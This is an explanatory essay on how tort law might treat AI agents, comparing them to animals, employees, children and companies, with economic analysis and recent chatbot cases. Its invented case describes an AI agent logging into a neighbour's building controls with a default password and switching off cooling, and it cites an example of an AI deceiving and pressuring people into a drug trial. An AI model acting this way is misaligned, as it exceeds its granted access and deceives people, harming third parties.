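# Animals, employees, children and companies as legal models for AI agents

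## Why compare an AI agent to an animal, an employee, a child or a company?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world with little supervision. It may send messages, spend money, change files or operate other people's software. Definitions vary, but they share that core. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), for example, covers systems able to plan and act "with little or no human oversight". For lawyers, the acting matters more than the planning, because somebody has to bear the loss when an agent causes damage. The Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock points out in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that a system that can change the world can also damage it.

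When no statute settles who pays for the damage an AI agent does, judges and lawyers look for something familiar that also acts on its own. The animal, the employee, the child and the company recur as models in the legal literature. The literature review *AI is Like…* lists many other comparisons, including brains, aliens, demons and parrots, but these four have the advantage that a great deal of case law already covers who is liable for harm done by dogs, servants, children and companies.

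### An invented case

Suppose a bakery on an industrial estate subscribes to an AI agent, and the office manager tells it to reduce the site's electricity charges. The agent finds the estate's building-control system, logs in with a factory-default password and turns off the cooling in the unit next door, where a florist keeps stock. By morning, flowers worth $60,000 are dead. Nobody told the agent to touch the florist's unit. The company that built the agent had seen it try default passwords during testing but had not told the bakery.

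The company that built the agent is the developer, a term that also covers whoever trains the underlying AI model. The bakery is the deployer because it put the agent to work. The manager who typed the instruction is the user. In a one-person business, the deployer and the user would be the same person. The florist is the victim and had no prior connection to any of the others.

The florist has no contract with any of them, so its claim falls under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs outside contract. In negligence, a person pays for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the florist would have to show what the bakery or the developer should have done differently. Under strict liability, a person pays even if they took reasonable care. In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) gives the example of a farmer who must pay when a pet wolf kills a neighbour's chickens,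 however tame the wolf had always been. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship. An employer, for example, pays for many wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

None of this lets the florist sue the agent. A defendant normally has to be a legal person, meaning anything that the law lets hold rights or duties in its own name, such as a human or a company. Michalski (2018) says in *How to Sue a Robot* that a robot is property, so an injured person has to sue its owner. In agency law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that both have to be persons. Engineers use the word "agent" more loosely, and calling an AI system an agent does not make it one in law.

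Each of the four comparisons changes who owes the florist money, and when.

| If the agent is like | The florist can claim from | On condition that |
|---|---|---|
| an animal | the bakery, as its keeper | the bakery knew of this agent's habit of breaking in (no such condition if a court ranks the agent with wolves) |
| an employee | the bakery, as its employer | turning off the cooling fell within the scope of employment, the range of an employee's acts for which the employer must pay |
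| a child | whoever stands in the parent's place, arguably the developer | that party knew of the habit and did not take reasonable care to control it |
| a company | the agent itself | the agent has money of its own; the bakery and the developer lose only what they put into it |

On these facts, the florist could recover anything from the full sum to nothing, depending on the comparison. Under the rule for ordinary animals, the bakery owes nothing because it knew of no bad habit, although the florist could still try to prove negligence. If the bakery is treated as an employer, it might owe the full sum, however carefully it chose the agent. Only the comparison with a child could make the developer liable, and that depends on whether the parent is the company that formed the agent's habits or the business that had it in its care that night. Who pays matters for safety as well as fairness,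 because a developer that never pays has less reason to fix the problems its testers find.

### How courts reason by analogy

Choosing among the four comparisons is ordinary legal reasoning. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges build much of the law case by case. A judge facing an unsettled question compares the new dispute with past decisions, noting similarities and differences, and finds a principle that explains the similarities that matter. Cofone (2018) adds in *Servers and Waiters* that this method does not require a full theory, since judges can agree that two cases should be treated alike while disagreeing about the deeper reasons.

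However, any two things are alike in some respect, so a likeness matters only if it bears on the purpose of the rule that the court wants to borrow. A wolf's owner is liable for harm it causes, even without being at fault, because keeping a wolf exposes the neighbours to an unusual danger from an animal that nobody can fully predict. An AI agent that nobody can fully predict resembles the wolf in the respect that matters to this rule, and neither their physical differences nor any fondness people feel for the agent is relevant.

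Cofone makes a similar point about bodies. An engineer may distinguish a robot from a program by its body, but a body matters to an American court because tort law treats physical damage and purely financial loss differently, and often refuses compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. The florist's claim is for physical damage because its flowers died, even though the agent had no body with which to touch the thermostat.

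The legal scholar Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, describes choosing an analogy as a back-and-forth process. A court starts with the problem, which here is harm from a system whose acts no human directly chose. It identifies the law's aim in such cases and tries a comparison that fits that aim. Then it tests the comparison "up", against the general principles behind it, and "down", against other cases, real or imagined. If the results look wrong, the court drops the comparison or restates the aim, and starts again. Lior likens this to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the point at which general principles and particular judgments no longer need adjusting to fit each other.

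Her example is the early internet, which courts compared at various times to a highway and to a place. In 1999 a federal appeals court compared putting another firm's trademark in the hidden code of one's own web pages to putting up a misleading billboard beside a road. A year later a federal court in New York doubted the comparison, because a driver who has taken the wrong exit cannot easily turn back, while a web user can return with a click. The two situations looked alike, but they differed in how much harm the confusion did, which was what mattered.

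### The objections, and Lior's reply

Legal thinkers have long distrusted this method. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, accused judges who used legal fictions of taking power that belonged to the legislature. In 1926 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned about metaphors in law: "starting as devices to liberate thought, they end often by enslaving it". He was deciding whether a parent company had to pay for an injury on its subsidiary's streetcar line, and comparing an AI agent to a company raises a similar question.

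Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, applies this warning to machines that select and attack targets on their own. Lawyers have compared these machines with weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and war dogs, and the choice of comparison can decide a dispute before anyone has argued it. For example, the law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A machine that counts as a weapon is lawful because a commander can use it in a way that meets this requirement, but one that counts as a soldier is unlawful because it cannot itself tell the two apart. Crootof finds that people on both sides of the debate over a ban switch comparisons to suit their arguments, and admits to having done the same in *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, published by Just Security.

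She argues that all these analogies mislead people and then limit what they can imagine. Calling the machine a weapon understates its capacity to act alone, while calling it a soldier, a child or a dog overstates that capacity, since its operator or a hacker can rewrite the software or take direct control. All the comparisons also suggest a single thing with a single body, but the system might be a swarm of drones or a piece of malware.

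Crootof rejects the dog and the child partly because the law of war has almost no rules to borrow on how to treat either one's mistakes. That reason doesn't apply to the florist, because tort law has many rules on both. Her point about bodies does apply fully, because a developer may run thousands of copies of one model for different customers at the same time, while a dog or an employee has only one body.

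There is also some evidence that early comparisons persist. Lior cites the legal scholar Kyle Graham's work on radio and television defamation and the first airplane accidents, where courts tended to fixate on an old analogy while the technology changed. Michalski expects the same of lawsuits against robots, because rules of procedure build on earlier rules, so a model will be difficult to reverse once adopted.

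Lior accepts much of this but still holds that courts need analogies. She argues that critics of analogies have offered nothing better, and that lawyers who gave them up would only have fewer tools for the same disputes. She adds that commercial AI differs from weapons in the scale and frequency of the damage it may do, and that it comes in so many forms that the right comparison can vary with the circumstances and change over time. Crootof similarly allows that a self-driving truck may be a "vehicle" for the purpose of speed limits and a "driver" or "employee" when deciding who pays for a collision.

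Crootof and Lior differ most over the remedy. Crootof wants new law for situations that no analogy fits. A legislature can write new law, but a judge hearing the florist's claim has to decide it under existing law, so Lior seems right on this point. Her reply to the worry that analogies harden is weaker. Moving back and forth corrects a bad analogy only if courts keep revisiting it, and Graham's examples suggest that they can be slow to do so.

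### The comparison since 1981

Lawyers and others were comparing intelligent machines with animals and servants long before AI agents were on sale. In *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig (1981) focused mainly on crimes by humanoid robots. He sorted harmful AI behaviour into four kinds, then reviewed existing legal categories that a law of robots might build on. According to Lior, the category he found useful for liability was agency.

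Lehman-Wilzig (2007) kept to that view in a later talk. He observed that ancient law demanded closer supervision of a goring ox than of a sheep, and he concluded from the history of childhood that rights and duties should grow with capability. But he thought the relationship between an employer and a servant or agent was especially relevant. In his examples, an employer tells a butler, who is a servant, how to do the job, but tells an airline pilot, who is an agent, only what to achieve. He argued that as AI systems make more decisions for themselves, they become less like the butler and more like the pilot, and agency law becomes more useful. He was not asking which rule makes people take better care, as a tort lawyer would.

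The American lawyer Matthew Scherer applied the comparison to compensation in a series of posts in June 2016. In the opening post, he considered what the owner of an AI system would owe if the law treated the system like a company, an animal, an employee, a child or, more provocatively, a prisoner. He did not choose among these models in that post. He expected readers' choices to depend on how sceptical they were of AI and whether they could accept a machine as a person.

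In the next instalment, *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (2016), Scherer leaned toward the company as a model. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. A system that keeps learning after the sale may do things its maker could neither foresee nor control, so makers who fear liability will build systems that learn less. Investors once faced a similar problem, because a failed business could cost its owners everything they had. Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners lose only what they put into it, addressed that problem, and Scherer thought that AI systems might eventually need a comparable status.

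Three law-review articles addressed the subject in 2018. Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* examined the legal status of autonomous systems, a question that spans agency, animal law and the law of business organisations. Michalski compared robots with employees, children, animals, subsidiaries and several other things, found that none fitted, and proposed borrowing from many of them to create a new category for lawsuits. Cofone preferred to place each system on a scale from tool to person, based on traits such as how unpredictable it is and how far people treat it as human.

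In 2020, Lior considered products, animals, slaves, "electronic persons", and the aviation and vaccine industries as models for AI as a whole. Lior chose the employer, who would pay even without being at fault, arguing that the rival comparisons all reduce to a human principal answering for something that cannot pay. Scherer had used the same comparison in 2016 to support a milder rule, under which the employer must take care in choosing and supervising the system. Two people can therefore agree that an AI agent is like an employee and still disagree about whether a bakery that took care owes the florist anything.

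Weinstock has since revived the animal comparison. He sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far a responsible party answers for them and can control them. A Pomeranian is tame and does little harm, a pit bull is tame but dangerous, a fox is wild but does little harm, and a wolf is both wild and dangerous. Unlike Scherer's wolf, whose owner always paid for the harm, Weinstock's wolf has no owner. He imagines thousands of layers of agents reporting to other agents, until nobody can connect the harm with any principal. For such agents he uses the company as a model, and suggests thinking in advance about a form of incorporation so that a victim would have something to sue.

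## How does a liability rule change what a developer spends on safety?

When a court makes someone pay the florist, every other developer learns what a similar accident would cost. Economists who study accident law concentrate on this effect on future conduct, asking whether a rule leads people to take the right amount of care and the right number of risks. In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005) surveys this work, which began with the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner in the early 1970s.

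### The accident model

In the simplest model, only the developer can reduce the risk, and the victim is a stranger. The developer spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x). This probability falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The expected harm, p(x)h, is the average loss per deployment over many similar deployments. Society bears both the spending on care and the harm from accidents, so the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h.

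Suppose that an accident would do $10 million of harm and the developer has three options.

| Precaution | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Testing | $50,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $120,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $170,000 |

Testing is the best choice. It costs $50,000 and removes $100,000 of expected harm. Adding monitoring would make accidents even rarer, but it would cost another $70,000 and remove only another $50,000 of expected harm.

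Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident, so its expected costs are the totals in the last column, and it chooses testing. Under negligence, the court decides what reasonable care requires. If that is testing, a developer that tests spends $50,000 and owes nothing if an accident still happens. Doing nothing would cost it an expected $200,000 in damages, and monitoring would cost $120,000 with no legal benefit, so it again chooses testing.

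Courts need more information under negligence than under strict liability, however. Under strict liability, a judge who knows that the agent caused the harm only needs to measure it. Under negligence, the judge must also know what the developer did and what each precaution would have cost and achieved. A court's mistakes about precautions would then change what developers do. A developer would take no precautions if the court required none, and would add monitoring if the court wrongly required it, because the $120,000 cost of complying is still less than the $150,000 it would expect to pay if it only tested.

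### Care and the amount of activity

Negligence and strict liability can lead to different numbers of deployments even when they lead to the same level of care. Suppose a deployment is worth $100,000 to the developer before it pays for care or accidents. Under negligence, the developer spends $50,000 on testing and deploys, because the victims bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm. The total cost is $150,000, so society is $50,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would bear the full $150,000, so it does not deploy.

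Shavell explains that negligence leads to too much activity because an injurer who takes due care each time doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. A court could in principle call the deployment itself careless, but it would have to decide how much of the activity is worthwhile, which courts rarely try to do. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point about AI in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. A victim must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current American law, not building or deploying the system doesn't count as one. This limit may matter more for AI agents than for cars, since a developer can start another thousand copies very quickly. A thousand deployments like the one above would cause ten accidents on average, and a developer that had tested would pay for none of them.

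This argument for strict liability assumes that the developer collects everything the deployment is worth. Suppose the deployment also brings $80,000 of benefits to people who pay nothing for it. It should then go ahead, because it is worth $180,000 and costs $150,000. Strict liability still stops it, because the developer weighs only its own $100,000. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) raised the worry that strict liability would hold back innovation, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) develops it into a qualified defence of negligence liability. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is an AI model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. If the developer had to pay for every such misuse, it might withdraw the lessons from everyone.

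Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that outside benefits are a reason to subsidise the benefits rather than excuse the harm. He adds that developers who can reduce risk cheaply will mostly do so rather than give up useful products. The subsidy argument suits legislatures better than courts, because judges can choose a liability rule but cannot grant subsidies. The critics have some historical support. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists COVID vaccines and rocket launches among the innovations that the United States has shielded from liability. This doesn't show that the shield caused the innovation, but vaccines do protect people who never took them, which is the kind of outside benefit that Ramakrishnan has in mind.

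### Care that courts cannot see

A negligence rule encourages only those precautions that a victim can prove the defendant skipped. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. Courts cannot find this out and so cannot require it, which leaves a driver who worries only about negligence with no legal reason to do it. Under strict liability, drivers pay for the harm they cause, so they have a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those a court could not verify. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be how persistently testers look for problems, or whether an engineer investigates an odd line in a log.

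New precautions raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the developer found a way to monitor its agent for $30,000 instead of $70,000. Testing and monitoring would then cost $80,000 and leave $50,000 of expected harm, bringing the total cost down to $130,000. Under strict liability, the developer would save $20,000 by adopting the method. Under negligence, it would spend $30,000 on the method and save nothing until courts learned of it and raised the standard. Weil gives this as a main reason for preferring strict liability for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe and many of the necessary precautions have yet to be invented.

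Users can also take precautions, but they may take fewer if the developer bears every loss. When the careless person is the victim, courts have long reduced or refused compensation. An AI agent, however, usually involves a third party besides the developer and the victim, namely the business or person using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard economic advice that when several parties can each reduce harm, a party that never pays for it will invest too little in preventing it. The paper criticizes the possibility that a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is liable while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

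The economists and lawyers Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi have proposed a rule for three parties. In *Liability for robots I* (2021), they start from the fact that a robot has no money or freedom to lose, so any incentive must work on people. They are particularly concerned with "design limitations", where a robot meets a situation that nobody foresaw. For example, a self-driving car might lack the information that one stretch of road is unusually slippery. Ordinary product law would not treat that gap as a defect, but more research or a later update might have prevented the crash.

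*Liability for robots II* (2021) proposes "manufacturer residual liability". A careless operator or victim bears the loss, but if both took due care, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect. Courts are fairly good at judging whether an operator ignored a warning, but they cannot judge how much safety research a manufacturer should have done. The rule therefore leaves that decision to the manufacturer, which has a reason to invest in safety because it pays for the remaining accidents. Operators who escape liability by being careful would not pay extra for a safer robot, but a manufacturer that expects fewer accident claims can charge less for one, which gives operators a reason to buy it.

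The main objection, which Guerra and colleagues prove themselves, is that a careful operator never pays for accidents and so uses the robot too much, unless the manufacturer can measure use and charge for the risk. That may be a small problem for AI agents, since developers often bill by use already. A harder problem is that the manufacturer pays nothing when the operator was careless. In their mathematical model nobody is careless, because everyone responds to the rule. In practice, a developer with careless customers would pay for fewer accidents, even if its own design made it easy to be careless. The proposal also assumes a human operator with some control. Without one, the rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence when the victim was careless. Many AI agents that work for hours unsupervised come close to that case.

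### Victims who cannot prove the cause

Neither strict liability nor negligence affects a developer whose victims cannot connect the harm to its agent. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. If agents from three developers all had access to the florist's cooling and no record shows which one turned it off, the probability for each developer is one third, so none of them pays. Some courts have instead divided the loss by probability, which would cost each developer $20,000 of the florist's $60,000. Shavell shows that this division can restore the right incentives if the court knows how risky each product is. Without that information, a court that split the loss equally would charge the safest developer too much and the most dangerous too little.

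Developers and deployers often decide what records exist. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that missing evidence is not neutral when the party facing the claim controlled the logs.

A developer can spend much less on safety when victims often fail to recover damages. Suppose strict liability applies to the $10 million accident, but victims succeed in only one case out of four. Without precautions, the developer expects to pay $50,000 in damages. Testing costs $50,000 and reduces expected damages only to $25,000, so the developer stops testing. The remedy in Shavell's survey is to divide the harm by the chance of being held liable, which raises the award to $40 million. Damages above the harm done are punitive damages, and on this reasoning they are appropriate when injurers often escape liability, whether or not they behaved wickedly.

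### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Someone who cannot pay the full amount they owe is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because they can lose no more than that. As a result, people with few assets start risky activities they should avoid, and then take too little care. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety. A developer with few enough assets would likewise skip even the testing in the $10 million example.

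Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Taking due care frees the injurer from liability completely under negligence but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability, so a poor injurer gains more from taking care under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* objects that this ranking depends on treating care as effort, and that strict liability produces more care if care costs money. Money matters partly because a victim can't collect a dollar already spent on care, so that dollar costs the injurer slightly less than a dollar. Shavell accepts this effect in his survey but finds it small when accidents are rare. At a 1% chance of an accident, the saving is about one cent per dollar, so his ranking probably holds for the kind of accident in the table.

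Judgment-proof injurers also buy too little insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Legislatures can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that either requirement may prevent poorer people from taking part in worthwhile activities. It also argues that compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is, since otherwise the customer takes less care. An insurer of AI agents would find safety research about as hard to judge as a court would, although it could at least demand access before selling a policy.

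The problem is most severe for catastrophes. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate, because no company or insurer could pay and the courts might no longer be working. He therefore wants developers to pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

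Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and, unable to recruit enough people honestly, deceives and pressures people into joining. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes these damages as one part of Weil's package, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance that grows with a system's dangerous capabilities.

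Weil acknowledges that American law is an obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and dislike awards many times larger than the harm, so he looks mainly to legislatures. The award also depends on the 0.2% estimate, which is open to dispute. An expert who put the chance at 0.02% would cut the award to $200 million. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks earlier and with less information. That is true, but a jury needs a specific probability to calculate the award, while a regulator can require a sensible precaution without one.

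The proposal also has little force if developers expect few near misses, as Weil concedes in the discussion of his summary. His illustration leaves out how often they occur. If only one such deployment in ten produced a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Dividing the award by that one-in-ten chance would raise it to $20 billion, which many developers could not pay. Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil would guard against this by tying the award to how far precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one, but someone would have to estimate that effect too.

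### Looking for dangers

A developer has to look for the risks that the table treats as already known, and liability can make it reluctant to look. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages leading developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society relies on them to find. For example, the test report that records an agent's use of default passwords would be the florist's best evidence. Under Weil's scheme, an internal estimate of catastrophic risk could add billions of dollars to an award. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs support from regulation, with government or independent experts checking that developers investigate properly.

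Shavell notes that excusing people for accidents they could not foresee gives them less reason to learn about risks. The rule for ordinary animals has the same weakness, because it covers only known habits. Strict liability gives a developer more reason to find a danger before it causes harm, because the developer must pay for the harm whether or not it could have foreseen it. However, the developer still has a reason to keep what it finds secret.

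### Five tests

These difficulties give five tests for any rule that a court or legislature might borrow from the law of animals, employees, children or companies.

1. Does the rule reach whoever can make the agent safer? For the florist's loss that means the developer at least, whose testers had seen the habit, and perhaps the bakery as well.
2. Does it reward care that a court cannot see? A developer should gain from good safety research even if no judge could ever have required it.
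3. Does it restrain deployments that cost more than they are worth? It should stop the $100,000 deployment with a full cost of $150,000, but not one whose benefits to everyone exceed its costs.
4. Does it reward looking for dangers? A developer that finds a bad habit and fixes it should end up better off than one that never looked.
5. Does it leave someone able to pay? The money may come from the developer, the deployer or an insurer, but it has to be enough to cover the harm.

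## How do courts and regulators treat AI agents now?

Courts have decided most AI cases so far without comparing the system to an animal, an employee, a child or a company. They start from the tool view, which treats an AI system as an instrument and its acts as those of whoever makes or uses it. Deborah DeMott, a scholar of agency law, also argues that AI agents are instruments. A rule borrowed from the law of dogs or employees is worth adopting only if it does better on the five tests than the tool view.

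Most of the decisions concern chatbots and search summaries, which do little more than produce statements. These decisions are still the closest thing to precedent for a system that takes actions, such as logging in to a neighbour's cooling controls.

### An airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, by Hong and Foster, describes the best-known case. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, went to Air Canada's website to book a trip to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the lower prices that some airlines offer after a death in the family. According to its answer, customers could apply for the lower fare before the flight or within 90 days afterwards. Moffatt paid full price and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

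Air Canada refused because it did not accept applications after travel. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot used "misleading words", but pointed out that the answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt then brought a claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Law360 puts the claim at $880, the difference between the two fares.

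In February 2024, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), part of a discussion among law scholars, quotes the central paragraph. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot, though interactive, is still part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on it.

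The tribunal worded the separate-entity theory itself, to sum up an argument that the airline had never explained, but later writers often present it as the airline's own words. The security expert Bruce Schneier does so in *AI and Liability* (2026), which otherwise describes the case well. The argument would have failed even if a human employee had given the information, since companies are routinely liable for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal therefore had an easy case, and did not have to consider whether the result might be different for a more independent system.

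Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq, this required showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly let its chatbot give inaccurate information, and that Moffatt relied on the information and lost money as a result. The tribunal did not think that a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

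The decision does not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level ruling with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many more like it. The tribunal applied a negligence standard without explaining what reasonable care over a chatbot would have involved. It could hardly have done so, because the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The duty of care arose because Moffatt was a customer, so the florist would have to establish a duty on some other basis.

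### German courts and the argument from autonomy

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in western Germany, considered a better version of the airline's defence. A user asked the chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website whether the clinic's two directors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, although neither was. It answered two further questions by giving the directors specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued under the law against misleading business practices.

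The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had chosen any of its answers. Nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. An outside contractor had built the chatbot and, according to the clinic, trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which did not contain the false claim.

None of this helped the clinic. The court treated the chatbot as a technical means that the clinic used to talk to patients and had enough control over. It based its finding of control on what the clinic did after the complaint. The clinic switched the chatbot off, then had it changed to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to suppress that word in answers. The court also relied on a 2021 decision about a program that assembles contracts from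 a customer's answers. In that case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated each contract as the act of the company behind the program, although no human had worked on the contract. The court held the clinic responsible for its contractor's mistakes as well.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German cases as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. That seems right for websites. But the Hamm court's reasoning about control is harder to apply to an AI agent, which can go wrong in many more ways than a word filter can block. The bakery could perhaps have restricted its agent's access, but only the developer could have trained the agent not to try default passwords. If control is the reason for liability, the developer is at least as responsible as the bakery. The court did not have to compare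 the developer's responsibility with the clinic's, because the case was only against the clinic. Its decision may not stand, since CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice is open.

Sixteen days later a regional court in Munich ruled against Google, and the ruling drew international attention in June. The case, LG München I (2026), concerned the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The summary began with "yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices, and linked it to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

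German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes an infringement and someone who contributes to another person's. Search engines have long belonged to the second group, and had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich court put Google's summaries in the first group, for several reasons. Google's system had written its own text, with its own structure and advice to the reader. It had also produced claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, so the victims could not have sued the owners of those pages. And the public needs search engines to use the internet but can manage without summaries. Since Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, the court treated the output as Google's own statement.

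Google replied that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline. A publisher is liable for a false headline that readers can understand on its own, even if the article corrects it. The judges added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them.

The German rule that LG München I applied did not require the publisher to show that Google had been careless. That makes the ruling stricter than the Canadian one, but its remedy is milder. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awarded no damages. It did not decide whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only when someone complains, because the publisher had complained and Google had not corrected the text in response. If later courts adopt that limit, a first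 false statement will cost Google very little. Security Management reports that Google announced an appeal and stressed that the decision was not yet final.

German courts agree less about liability than *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) suggests. It sees them converging, and cites earlier rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg alongside Hamm and Munich. But PPC Land notes that the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the case because the summary was not false. Days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled the other way, rejecting trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) explains that the Berlin judges considered the operator to provide only the technical framework, and thought users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites. The different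 kinds of claim may explain part of the difference, but the Munich and Berlin courts also disagree about whose statement a summary is. Treating the AI as a mere tool does not settle this, because both courts could accept that view and still disagree about whether Google was using the tool to speak or to pass on what others had said.

### When the AI system is a product

The florist's other option is to sue the developer for selling a defective product. Product liability does not require a contract between the victim and the manufacturer, so it can protect a stranger. American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect.

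| Kind of defect | What the victim must show | An ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This item departed from its intended design | A bottle with a crack in the glass |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | A fuel tank in a part of the car that crumples |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | A medicine whose label omits a known side effect |

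A manufacturing defect is the easiest claim in principle, since the manufacturer is liable even if its quality control was excellent. But it rarely fits an AI agent, because every customer normally receives the same model and there is no faulty copy to compare with sound ones. A victim could argue that the harmful act departed from what the developer intended, but a general intention that an agent should be helpful and obey the law is not a specification like the design drawing of a bottle.

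A bad habit that every copy shares is more naturally described as a design defect, but the alternative design is hard to identify. Engineers can show where else a fuel tank could have gone, whereas the agent learned to try default passwords from a very large number of training examples, not from an instruction an engineer wrote. An expert for the florist would need the developer's records to show that different training would have removed the habit without making the agent much worse at its job. Even reproducing the failure may be difficult, because an agent can respond differently to the same instruction on another occasion, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time of the trial.

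The claim is easier to make when the missing safeguard is outside the model. A simple block on logins to systems the customer hadn't listed would have saved the flowers, and an expert can describe and price that block without explaining how the model learned. Victims are therefore likely to focus on filters, permissions and monitoring, even when the more important failure was in the training.

The florist has a good claim that the developer failed to warn, since testers had seen the behaviour and nobody told the bakery. The florist would still have to show that the bakery would have acted on a warning. Most victims will not have a test report to rely on, and developers don't have to warn about behaviour that nobody could have foreseen. Developers can also easily write warnings that are too broad, such as a notice that an agent "may make mistakes", which covers almost everything but doesn't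 mention passwords.

Design and warning claims depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, so they resemble negligence more than the label "strict product liability" suggests. Some legislatures have begun to class AI as a product by statute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which adapts the idea of a defect to systems that change. Under the Directive, courts assessing a defect consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

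In the United States, a victim may first have to persuade the court that software is a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information and ideas. The leading test case for AI was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to AI characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. She claimed, among other things, that the app's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers.

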